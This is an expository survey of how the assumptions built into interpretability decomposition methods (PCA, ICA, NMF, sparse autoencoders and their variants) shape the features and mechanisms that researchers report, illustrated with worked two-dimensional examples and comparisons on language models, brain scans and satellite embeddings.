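# How the assumptions built into interpretability methods shape the mechanisms researchers report

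## Decomposition methods and what each one assumes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The network learns the rules for these steps during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from the numbers inside a trained network, how it arrives at its output. They usually start by breaking these numbers into simpler parts with a mathematical procedure called a decomposition method. They then describe what each part responds to and how the parts affect one another, and publish that description as the network's mechanism. Each decomposition method makes its own assumptions about what the parts look like, and different methods sometimes produce different accounts of the same network. A reader therefore needs to know how much of an account comes from the network and how much from the method.

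Decomposition methods take apart the activation, the vector of numbers that a network produces at one layer for one input position. In a language model, a position is a token (a word or a fragment of one), and its activation may have thousands of entries. The simplest approach would be to study each entry, or neuron, on its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes the ideal case as an image classifier in which every neuron fires for one visual property, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Some neurons behave like this, but they seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) mentions one that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

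Researchers want to recover features, the properties of the input that the network itself represents or uses, but the term has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three. Their working definition was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. A decomposition method only produces latents, the units of the learned decomposition, which may or may not correspond to features.

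### One equation with many solutions

Most of the methods share one form:

x ≈ Dz

Here x is an activation with m entries. D is the dictionary, a matrix whose columns are directions in activation space, one per latent. The code z lists how much of each direction goes into x. A method fits D and the codes by making the squared error ‖x − Dz‖² small over a large set of activations.

A small error does not settle which dictionary is right. Take any invertible matrix R with one row and one column per latent. Then

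(DR)(R⁻¹z) = Dz

so the dictionary DR with the codes R⁻¹z rebuilds every activation exactly as well as D with z, although its columns point elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues make a similar point about networks themselves. If one multiplies a model's word embeddings (the vectors that stand for its input tokens) by a random invertible matrix M and corrects the following weights with M⁻¹, the model computes exactly the same outputs, but its coordinate axes now mean something different. An activation function that acts on each entry separately breaks this symmetry and makes the neuron axes special. Even there, features need not line up with the axes.

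Reconstruction alone does not determine which dictionary a method finds. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) expresses several popular methods as the same minimisation of squared error and shows that they differ only in the constraints they put on the dictionary and the codes. These constraints are a method's inductive bias, the assumptions that make it favour one decomposition over others that fit equally well.

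### Four ways to choose a dictionary

Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the columns of D to have unit length and be at right angles to each other. The first column is the direction along which the activations vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variance, and so on. For a given number of directions, no other linear reconstruction has a smaller squared error. PCA suits a network whose features lie at right angles and account for a lot of variance. Fel and colleagues point out that if every picture in a set of dogs contains a dog's head, the head adds nothing to the variance, so PCA may miss it.

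Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the entries of a code are statistically independent, so that the value of one carries no information about the others. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, show how much each part of this assumption narrows the choice of R. If we know only that the activations are an invertible linear mixture of some components, any invertible R is possible. Assuming that the components are independent, and scaling each to unit variance, leaves only rotations and reflections. These can't be ruled out in general because independent Gaussian variables with unit variance have the same joint distribution after any rotation or reflection. If at most one component is Gaussian, only the order and signs of the components remain ambiguous. ICA is therefore guaranteed to identify the network's features up to order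 and sign, provided that they are independent and non-Gaussian and that there are no more of them than the activation has entries.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every entry of D and z to be zero or positive. Parts can then add but not cancel, so NMF tends to produce pieces of things rather than contrasts between them. The data must also be non-negative, but many activations include negative values. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that work on neural networks has mostly used semi-NMF for this reason, which keeps the constraint on the codes but drops it for the dictionary. NMF has a unique solution only under further conditions, such as each part appearing almost alone in at least one data point.

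A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds activations from an overcomplete dictionary, one with more columns than the activation has entries, while using few of them at a time. An encoder computes the code and a decoder rebuilds the activation:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero; W, b, D and c are learned. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

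in which the second term adds up the sizes of the code's entries and λ sets how heavily they count. The quantity of real interest is L0, the average number of latents active at once, but a count gives training no slope to follow, so the sum of sizes stands in for it. Barez and colleagues explain why the columns of D usually have a fixed length: otherwise training could shrink the codes and stretch the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without switching any latent off. Other designs replace the penalty, as TopK does by keeping only the k largest entries.

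An SAE assumes that each activation combines a few columns of a large dictionary D. Under certain conditions, sparsity can determine the dictionary. Squires and Ravikumar rederive a classic result for codes with at most s non-zero entries, which says that if no 2s columns of D are linearly dependent, D is unique up to the order and scale of its columns. The condition involves 2s columns because two such codes differ in at most 2s entries, and D must not map that difference to zero. Ordinary SAE training does not impose this condition, so the result does not guarantee that the dictionary it learns is unique.

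These constraints measurably affect both reconstruction and stability. Fel and colleagues applied PCA, NMF and k-means (a clustering method that allows one active latent per activation) to a late layer of three image classifiers, using 16,000 images for each of ten classes. On the classifier ResNet50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. They then repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images and compared the directions. The ranking reversed on their measure of instability, where lower is better, with scores of 0.38 for PCA, 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means.

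### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Half of all inputs produce the activation a = (1, 0), and the other half produce b = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1.

PCA without centring (without first subtracting the average activation) starts from the average of xxᵀ, the matrix with rows (0.68, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.32). Its eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2. The first direction, (0.894, 0.447), points midway between a and b and captures the component they share. The second, (0.447, −0.894), runs along their difference. The resulting dictionary contains neither a nor b.

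NMF can fit the data exactly with a and b as its parts, with the two coordinate axes, or with any choice in between. One part must be a, because a lies on the edge of the non-negative region, but the other can point anywhere from b to the vertical axis. A sparse dictionary that allows only one active latent at a time must have a and b as its columns, because each activation needs its own column.

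| Dictionary | Method that returns it | Code of a | Code of b | L0 | b after setting its second coefficient to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, −0.894) | PCA | (0.894, 0.447) | (0.894, −0.447) | 2 | (0.8, 0.4) |
| a and b | Sparse dictionary; NMF | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | NMF | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.5 | (0.6, 0) |

ICA's independence assumption fails here because a and b never occur together, which makes their coefficients completely dependent. Standard ICA also subtracts the average activation first. The centered activations lie on a single line, so ICA can return only one component, the contrast between a and b.

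All three dictionaries in the table rebuild both activations without error, so the method alone determines which one is chosen. Researchers often test a latent by switching it off and watching what the network does. As the last column shows, switching off the second latent turns b into a different vector under each dictionary, so the same test is a different intervention on the network in each case.

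Independence is sometimes a better assumption than sparsity. If a and b instead occur independently, each on half of the inputs, the layer produces 0, a, b and a + b equally often. ICA's independence assumption then holds, and ICA recovers a and b. A sparse dictionary with room for a third latent is sparser if it gives a + b its own latent, because the average number of active latents falls from 1 to 0.75. An analyst who relied on this dictionary would report three parts, although the data have two.

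### Why sparse autoencoders became the standard tool

The linear representation hypothesis is one of two hypotheses about neural networks that made the SAE's assumptions seem right. It holds that a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. Elhage and colleagues argue that this suits how networks compute, because most of a network's computation consists of linear maps and a neuron in the next layer can read off a direction in one step. If the hypothesis is true, finding features means recovering a dictionary of directions from activations that are sums of them. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) derives dictionary learning from the hypothesis in this way.

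Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong claim, that directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak claim, that this holds for only some concepts. The weak claim has good support. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in activations, and adding a direction to an activation can steer a model's behaviour. The strong claim has apparent counterexamples, such as days of the week and months, which language models lay out on circles in two-dimensional planes. A circle can't be described as a single direction with a strength, and an SAE will cover it with several separate latents. Some researchers reply that correlated one-dimensional features, squeezed into one layer, could also produce a circle, so the interpretation of these cases is still disputed.

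Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours whose directions are 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. If only red is present, with strength 1, the reading along the red direction is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. If red and green are both present at that strength, each reads as only 0.5. If all three are, the vectors cancel and the activation is the same as for no colour. The scheme works as long as few features are active at once.

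Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements. They trained a model to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the model represented each of the two most important ones in its own dimension and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

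Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that conventional PCA and ICA return at most as many directions as the activation has entries. If language models represent more features than that, neither method can list them all. An overcomplete dictionary can contain more directions than entries, but overlapping features stay readable only if they activate sparsely. SAEs were also more practical than older sparse-coding methods because an SAE's encoder computes the code in one pass instead of solving a separate optimisation problem for each activation. Shu and colleagues trace the spread of SAEs from small language models in late 2023 to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024.

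Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can also arise in networks with enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Even if the hypothesis is true, the entries in a wide dictionary are only candidates for the model's true features. Shi and colleagues review a mathematical analysis in which the best possible SAE recovers the true features only under strict sparsity conditions. An SAE trained on activations that violate its assumptions still produces a dictionary and a reconstruction, and researchers cannot tell from this output that the assumptions were violated.

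### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes what an activation contains at one point in the network, and leaves out how the network produced it. A transcoder aims at that step. It has the same encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty, but it takes the input of a network component and predicts the component's output. The component is usually an MLP, the part of a language model's layer that transforms each position separately. With x for the MLP's input and y for its output, training minimises

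‖y − (Dz + c)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = ReLU(Wx + b)

Researchers who use a transcoder also assume that they can fairly describe what the MLP does as a sparse sum of simple steps, each of which checks the input for one pattern and writes one direction to the output. A low error shows that the transcoder and the MLP produce similar outputs on the data tested. It does not establish mechanistic faithfulness, which means that the transcoder reaches those outputs by the same steps as the MLP.

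Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder in a note that they labelled preliminary. It reads the activations x₁, …, x_L of several layers together, computes one shared code, and rebuilds each layer with that layer's own dictionary:

z = ReLU(W₁x₁ + … + W_L x_L + b), x̂ₗ = Dₗz + cₗ

The loss sums the squared errors of all the layers. Its sparsity penalty multiplies each latent's activity by the summed lengths of that latent's columns across the dictionaries. Researchers also train crosscoders on two models instead of several layers to see which latents the models share.

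Crosscoders assume that a concept appears in many places with a single strength, so one latent can represent it everywhere. *fmxcoders*, a 2026 ICML paper, tested this assumption across layers. In standard crosscoders, the average latent's activity depended on only one or two layers, even though the latents' dictionary columns had similar lengths across layers, which looks like evidence of a shared concept.

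### The earlier proof that some bias is unavoidable

Researchers working on images had met the same difficulty some years earlier. They wanted to learn disentangled representations from unlabeled images, meaning representations in which each coordinate tracks one underlying factor, such as an object's shape or position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without inductive biases on both the method and the data.

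Their theorem shows that two or more independent factors can be transformed in infinitely many ways into new factors that each depend on every old one but have the same joint distribution. The old and new factors can then generate identical data. A method given only the data cannot tell which set produced it, so whatever the method returns is entangled with respect to at least one of them. This argument is more general than the one based on the matrix R, because it allows non-linear transformations and holds even when the factors are known to be independent. The guarantee for ICA still stands because it assumes that the mixing is linear. Their paper stresses that methods may still succeed in practice, since real data may have structure that a well-chosen bias matches.

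"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" reports results from more than 12,000 trained models, covering six methods on seven image data sets with 50 random seeds for each hyperparameter setting. Seeds and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

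In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about SAEs on language models. They trained small transformers on artificial languages with known grammars and fitted SAEs with many different settings. For a language of arithmetic expressions, they replaced the model's activations with reconstructions from TopK SAEs and measured how often the model still produced valid expressions. The rate was 99.88% without normalisation and zero when the inputs and reconstructions were normalised. They also found latents that tracked grammatical properties, including one that was active only on adjectives. Forcing that latent to high or low values had essentially no visible effect on what the model wrote. Although the latent tracked a grammatical property, the experiment gave no sign that the model used it, so it does not count as a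 feature if a feature must be something the model uses.

### Three kinds of disagreement

Two methods may give different accounts of a network because they divide it into different parts. For example, one dictionary may have a latent for a concept, while the other has none or merges the concept with something else. Resolving the difference requires evidence about whether the network represents that concept separately and uses it.

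Two accounts of how a model answers a question can share the same input and answer but differ about the computation in between. For example, one may include an intermediate result, while the other goes directly from input to answer. Researchers can test this by changing the supposed intermediate result inside the network and seeing whether the answer changes with it.

Some accounts differ only in description, like the same distance given in miles and in kilometres. A fixed translation turns one account into the other, and both predict the same outcome for every experiment. This is true of the PCA dictionary and the sparse dictionary in the worked example, which are connected by an invertible R. They become rival claims once someone says the network itself works with one set of directions. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes 1.25 times the second entry of x, which gives 0 for a and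 1 for b. In the sparse dictionary, this neuron depends on a single latent. In the PCA dictionary, its value is 0.559 times the first coefficient minus 1.118 times the second. Both descriptions are correct, but only the sparse one identifies a unit that the neuron depends on alone. If the neuron instead computed the contrast between a and b, the PCA dictionary would give the simpler account.

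## Independent components, principal components and sparse dictionaries on the same activations

The two-neuron example shows that several methods can split the same activations differently and all reconstruct them exactly. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, looked for such differences in real language models. They fitted ICA to the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They compared the resulting components with those from PCA and from residual-stream SAEs that other groups had released for the same models.

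### How ICA chooses its directions

The procedure starts from one million activations per layer, recorded while the model processes a public text collection. It divides each activation by its length, because a few tokens produce activations so large that they would dominate the fit. This also discards any information the lengths carried. The procedure then whitens the data by subtracting the average activation and rescaling the space so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. PCA ranks directions by their variance, so it could not distinguish between them after whitening.

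The last step is to choose a rotation W. With the whitened activations as the rows of Z, the component scores are

S = ZWᵀ, with WWᵀ = I

and ICA picks the W for which the columns of S look least like samples from a Gaussian distribution. It measures this by the average of log cosh(s) over a column, which it moves as far as possible from the value that a Gaussian would give. The reason is that a sum of independent quantities is usually closer to Gaussian than the quantities themselves. A direction that mixes several sources should therefore look more Gaussian than one that isolates a single source.

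Properties that occur rarely give strongly non-Gaussian scores. Excess kurtosis, a common measure of this, is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and about 95 for a score that equals 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. In all three models, Liu and Han found values near zero for random directions, higher values for the SAEs' dictionary columns, and the highest for ICA. ICA was bound to have the highest values because it searches for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because SAEs are not trained to find such directions. It suggests that the two methods probably pick up some of the same structure.

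### Why researchers had dismissed ICA

Barez and colleagues write that early studies of ICA on language models found no gain in interpretability over SAEs, citing a 2023 paper by Cunningham, Huben and others that helped to establish SAEs. According to Liu and Han, that paper's ICA baseline was an unoptimised version of FastICA, the standard algorithm, from the general-purpose library scikit-learn. SAEBench, a later collection of tests for SAEs, mainly used PCA as its classical baseline, so it did not revisit the comparison with ICA.

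FastICA improves W step by step, and a fit normally counts as converged only when every component has stopped changing. On raw activations from GPT-2 Small, the fit converged in 2 of 12 layers. Dividing the activations by their lengths raised the number to 8. Liu and Han then also accepted fits in which 95% of the components had settled, flagging the remaining components as unstable, which raised the number to 10. For layers that still failed, they repeatedly halved the number of components until the fit passed.

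ICA's poor result in 2023 may therefore have been partly due to the code. Liu and Han have not shown that better code would have reversed it, because they used human labels and other benchmarks, whereas the earlier work scored interpretability automatically. Barez and colleagues leave open whether ICA is only a simple baseline or a method with a lot of room for improvement.

Human annotators examined 150 randomly chosen components and labeled 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert then tested each label by writing prompts that should or should not activate the component, and found 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported. One component, for example, scored −22.7 on "after" in a sentence about a puppy running after a ball, and only 1.5 when "through" replaced it. The annotators did not label SAE latents in the same way, so the audit provides no basis for ranking the two methods.

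ICA's objective may also have made the labelling easier. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text each component needs before it responds, and found that the more non-Gaussian components needed less (rank correlation between −0.41 and −0.50). A component that responds to a single word is easy to label from a few examples. Because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, it will tend to find such components whatever else the network represents.

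### How far the two dictionaries agree

Liu and Han matched each ICA component to the SAE dictionary column with the highest absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most components had only a moderate match. Among the components the annotators examined in GPT-2 Small, the lowest cosine was 0.10, the median 0.44 and the highest 0.75. The values were almost the same in the other two models.

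The square of the cosine is the share of a component's squared length that lies along the matching column. A cosine of 0.44 corresponds to about 19%, and one of 0.75 to about 56%. The lowest values are about what chance would produce. The worst-matched Gemma 2 2B component in the sample had a cosine of 0.09. The best match between a direction and 16,000 random ones in that model's 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.08.

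Similar directions also tended to activate on the same text. On the passage that most strongly activated an ICA component, the nearest SAE latent was active in the examples with medium and high cosines and inactive in those with low cosines. A low cosine does not prove that the SAE missed something, because several latents together could cover a direction that no single latent matches. Searching for the nearest latent would not reveal this.

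The published descriptions sometimes differed even where the directions agreed. The annotators called one Gemma component "female-centered narrative", but the nearest SAE latent, with a cosine of 0.73, had a public label about positive affirmations and encouragement. Liu and Han measured the latent's activation at 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's enthusiasms, 77.0 on the same sentence about a man, and 40.75 on one about a man who likes cars, football and video games. These few new prompts were enough to show that the two accounts differed mostly because of the labels.

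### One sentence under both methods

Liu and Han also ran GPT-2 Small on a sentence about a woman who stops at a bank, where she waits to deposit a check and withdraw cash. They picked the strongest ICA component and the strongest SAE latent at each token, and plotted them across the sentence. The SAE latents mostly peaked at one token or a very short span. An ICA component the annotators had labelled "financial" became active around "bank" and stayed active near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". Its score stayed close to zero in a sentence about studying at a library.

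The two objectives can explain this difference. Suppose that the activation at "deposit" combines a direction for the financial context with a direction for the word itself. The SAE's sparsity penalty applies to each token separately, as if tokens were independent, and its dictionary can hold tens of thousands of latents. Using one latent for "deposit in a financial passage" incurs a smaller penalty than using separate latents for the context and the word, just as a + b got its own latent in the earlier example. If "bank" and "cash" get such latents too, none of them stays active for the whole passage.

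ICA finds at most 768 components in GPT-2 Small, too few to assign one to every combination of word and context. It also gives every component a score at every token, with no penalty for staying active. A component that scores high throughout a financial passage still rarely scores high over a million tokens of mixed text, so its scores are strongly non-Gaussian.

The plot therefore does not show whether GPT-2 Small itself tracks a financial context. It covers only one sentence and omits any SAE latent that was active throughout but never the strongest at any token. A better test would remove the financial component from the whole span and check whether the model's later predictions about money change. If they did, there would be stronger evidence that the component is a feature.

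### Predicting and editing with a few components

Two SAEBench tests compare the methods on more than single examples. The first, sparse probing, selects the k components or latents whose average activity best separates one class of texts, such as world news, from others, and trains a linear classifier on only those k. Over eight data sets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with the public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, ICA also beat SAEs with smaller dictionaries, so a small dictionary alone does not explain its result.

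If ICA keeps as many components as the activation has entries, its scores and those of a full PCA are invertible linear transformations of each other, so a linear classifier given all of them would have the same information in both cases. The gap between ICA and PCA at small k therefore comes from the choice of axes, and choosing them by non-Gaussianity worked better than choosing them by variance.

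The second test, targeted probe perturbation, takes a classifier for each class, sets the N components most associated with one class to zero, and measures how much that classifier's performance drops compared with the others. ICA did better than the public SAEs when N was small or medium, but at larger N the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook it. A hundred components make up 13% of a full ICA basis for GPT-2 Small but only about 0.3% of a dictionary with 30,000 latents, so removing more ICA components soon harms the classifiers for other classes too.

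The ranking therefore depends on how many components an analyst wants to edit. Liu and Han warn against relying on this second test alone, since its results can change with the benchmark's settings. The test also measures what classifiers can detect in an activation, not what the model generates. Liu and Han recommend ICA as a low-compute first look at a layer, and SAEs when an analyst needs a large, detailed dictionary.

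### Does ICA's success show that the sources are independent?

Neuroscientists have debated this question about functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records blood flow in thousands of small volumes of the brain called voxels. In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) applied two ICA algorithms, FastICA and InfoMax, to scans of people looking at faces, houses, cats and other kinds of image. They first had to regroup the recordings by kind of image, because ICA found only one general task-related component in the original recordings. The components then identified what the person was seeing with 82% accuracy for FastICA and 89% for InfoMax. The method worked even though they judged that its independence assumption was "surely violated".

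Daubechies and her colleagues argued that ICA succeeds on brain scans because the activity patterns are sparse and well separated. In a scan of 10,000 voxels, two patterns that cover 100 voxels each are independent if they share exactly one voxel, since 1% of 1% of 10,000 is 1. If they share none, they are only one voxel short of independence, so small, separate patterns are nearly independent whatever caused them. Two patterns of 5,000 voxels each would have to share 2,500 to be independent, and they would be completely dependent if they shared none. Daubechies and her colleagues concluded that researchers should build their tools around sparsity.

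Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, rejected this conclusion. They pointed out that the simulations behind it had changed sparsity and the shape of the distribution together. Where ICA failed, the simulated sources had two peaks and near-Gaussian kurtosis, which violates these two algorithms' assumptions. Calhoun and colleagues then simulated independent sources with the same distributions. FastICA's error (0 is perfect separation) was 0.038 for small active regions and 0.31 for large ones, but fell to 0.018 for regions that covered nearly all the voxels and were therefore hardly sparse. A more flexible ICA algorithm separated the sources well in every case.

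Part of the dispute is about what "sparse" means. A score that equals 1 on 99% of voxels has the same excess kurtosis as one that equals 1 on 1% of them, because in both cases 1% of voxels differ from the rest. Calhoun and colleagues note that a measure of sparsity depends on which value counts as zero. The shape of the distribution explains ICA's results in both sets of simulations, whichever definition is used.

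Both sides accept that ICA can succeed when its sources are not strictly independent. *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation* describes ICA as effective when its independence assumptions hold. Even if this is true, ICA's success does not show that those assumptions hold. For example, the financial component in GPT-2 Small is a direction with rare, large scores that a person can interpret, but this does not show that finance is independent of the other topics in the text. Similarly, an SAE's success does not show that its sparsity assumption holds.

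### Rotation and the resemblance between brains and networks

NMF allows only non-negative entries, so its result depends on the individual axes, which are neurons in a network and voxels in a brain scan. If all the activations are rotated, the PCA directions, the ICA components and the best dictionary under an SAE's loss rotate with them, but the NMF parts generally do not.

The earlier example shows why. Before rotation, one NMF part had to be a = (1, 0), because a lay on the edge of the non-negative region. Rotating a and b by 30 degrees anticlockwise moves them to about (0.87, 0.50) and (0.12, 0.99). Their entries are still non-negative, but neither activation lies on the edge any more, so the first part can point anywhere between the horizontal axis and the rotated a. Semi-NMF does not depend on the axes in this way, because its dictionary is unconstrained.

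Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, confirmed the contrast in simulated data. They rotated the data, extracted components and then undid the rotation. The PCA components were the same as those from the unrotated data, but the NMF components were different.

In the human visual cortex, the ventral pathway appears to recognise objects, the lateral pathway to handle motion and social information, and the dorsal pathway to guide action. Yet image classifiers seemed to match all three about equally well. The usual measures of alignment ignore rotations, so they cannot detect whether a brain area and a network represent images along the same axes. Marvi and colleagues built a measure that can. It applies a sparse form of NMF to each system's responses, records which pairs of images produce their strongest response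 in the same component, and compares these records between systems. The table gives their results for AlexNet, a trained image classifier.

| Measure | Affected by rotation | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction of brain responses | No | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| Similarity between pairs of images | No | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| Sparse component alignment | Yes | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

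The scores are comparable only within a row. AlexNet matches the dorsal pathway best under linear prediction. Under sparse component alignment, it clearly matches the ventral pathway, and its scores for the other two are close to those of an untrained network. These results are compatible because linear prediction tests whether any combination of the network's units can predict the brain's responses, while sparse component alignment tests whether the two systems also divide images among their components in a similar way.

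A claim that a network resembles the brain therefore needs to specify which transformations the comparison ignores. The choice of rotation-sensitive measure also affects the result. When Marvi and colleagues paired the same NMF components one to one, they found only modest similarity for all three pathways. Sensitivity to the axes is useful only if the axes are meaningful. They may be meaningful in a layer whose activation function acts on each neuron separately, but the residual stream has no such function.

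Katuwal, Koparkar and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Symbolic Structure in Health Foundation Models*, found a similar pattern when comparing networks trained on wearable sensor data, one on pulse readings and another on movement. When they paired components one to one, ICA gave a few very strong matches, whereas NMF gave weaker matches across many components. A summary of match strength over all pairs was 0.39 for NMF, 0.21 for ICA and 0.32 for the models' original coordinates. An analyst using ICA could therefore conclude that the models share a few features closely, while one using NMF could conclude that they share many features loosely. The differences almost vanished when they allowed any linear map between the models, because such a map can undo the choice of components.

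### Earth embeddings and an untrained dictionary

In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) compared PCA, ICA, NMF and SAEs on AlphaEarth, a model that summarises a year of satellite images in 64 numbers for every 10-metre pixel of land. They also trained an SAE whose dictionary stayed fixed at random directions, so that only its encoder could learn. Any property this SAE shares with the ordinary ones does not depend on a learned dictionary.

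| Decomposition of AlphaEarth | Variance unexplained, 16 active | Median distance over which activity stays similar | Alignment with 20 groups of land-cover and similar concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 30% | 200–270 km | Median of 9 groups per component |
| Trained SAE | 2.7% | 20–33 km | 88% of latents match at most one |
| SAE with a random dictionary | 22% | 23 km | 89% of latents match at most one |

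ICA and NMF components varied over the same distances as PCA components, and neither method reconstructed the embeddings as well as the trained SAEs. SAEs have an advantage over PCA even when both use 16 active components, because PCA uses the same 16 for every pixel, while an SAE chooses 16 of its 1,024 latents for each one. That choice alone can carry about 116 bits, which helps explain why even random directions did better than PCA. Training the dictionary cut the unexplained variance by another factor of eight, which is good evidence that the trained SAEs had learned something about the embeddings.

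The concept scores are much weaker evidence. Of the trained latents in the table, 80% matched no concept group and 8% matched exactly one. Benson and colleagues attribute this to sparsity. To count as a match, a latent had to separate a class from other pixels with a score of at least 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A latent that is inactive on most pixels can reach that score only if it is active on at least 30% of the pixels in the class (or of those outside it). With 16 of 1,024 latents active at a time, the average latent is active on 1.6% of pixels. Few latents can match even one group, so nearly all look specific.

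The trained SAEs also seemed to reveal finer geographical detail than the other methods, but so did the random dictionary. Benson and colleagues found that the leading SAE latents were in effect pieces of the leading principal components, each restricted to one region of the world. The SAE latents in the sentence about the bank were similarly local in the text. Liu and Han compared ICA only with trained SAEs. Running an SAE with a random dictionary on the same sentence would show how much of the single-token pattern comes from sparsity alone.

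## Which concepts different sparse autoencoder designs can find

SAE designs differ mainly in how the encoder turns an activation into a sparse code. Researchers usually compare them by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that designs with similar curves may not be interchangeable, because each encoder restricts the shape of the region in which a latent can be active, and therefore which concepts a single latent can pick out. A concept here means any labelled group of inputs, such as nouns or pictures of dogs, whether or not the network uses that grouping.

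### Encoders as projections

An SAE's encoder first gives every latent a score, v = Wx + b, and then turns the scores into a code z. Hindupur and colleagues analyse this step as a projection, which returns the point closest to v in some allowed set S:

z = the π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖²

The table applies four encoders to the scores (0.9, 0.5, −1).

| Encoder | Allowed codes | Resulting code |
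|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No negative entries | (0.9, 0.5, 0) |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.6 | Combines two projections | (0.9, 0, 0) |
| TopK, k = 1 | No negative entries, at most k non-zero | (0.9, 0, 0) |
| Sparsemax | No negative entries, sum of exactly 1 | (0.7, 0.3, 0) |

JumpReLU keeps a score unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. It combines a projection onto the non-negative codes with a projection onto the corners of a cube, which are the points whose entries are all 0 or 1.

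A latent's receptive field is the region of activation space where the latent is active. For a ReLU latent, this region is the half-space where w·x + b is positive, which lies on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU's threshold moves the boundary but keeps it flat. One such latent can be active on every example of a concept and on nothing else only if the concept is linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can separate it from the rest of the data.

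A TopK latent is active when its score is among the k largest. Without a bias, doubling the length of an activation doubles every score and keeps their order, so a latent that is active at one point is active along the whole ray from the origin through that point. Its receptive field therefore consists of pyramids with their tips at the origin, and it can isolate a concept only if the concept occupies a range of directions that no other concept shares. TopK also allows the same number of latents for every input, which suits data in which all concepts vary along the same number of dimensions.

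Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that real networks break both assumptions. Some features seem to depend on an activation's length as well as its direction. A model may also represent the truth of a statement along one direction, while the circle of weekdays described earlier takes up two dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues also list such circles as evidence against linear separability, but this is less convincing, because a straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six.

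### A design based on distance

SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) is their attempt to remove both restrictions. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, a point in activation space, and its score falls with the squared distance to that point:

z = Sparsemax(−λ‖x − w₁‖², …, −λ‖x − wₛ‖²)

Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the remaining entries sum to 1. Suppose three prototypes lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1, with λ = 2. The middle latent is the only active one between −0.25 and 0.25. From there out to ±0.75, it and one neighbour are both active. Its receptive field is therefore the bounded interval from −0.75 to 0.75. No single ReLU or TopK latent whose receptive field has its tip at the origin could produce this interval. The number of active latents can also vary between inputs.

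SpaDE is itself biased towards concepts that occupy separate places. In the earlier example where a and b occur independently, SpaDE can reach zero loss by placing one prototype on each of the four activations, provided λ is large enough. This is possible because its penalty depends only on the distance between an activation and its active prototypes. An analyst would then count four parts instead of two. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only mutually exclusive concepts and that strong sparsity can make SpaDE's latents too specialised.

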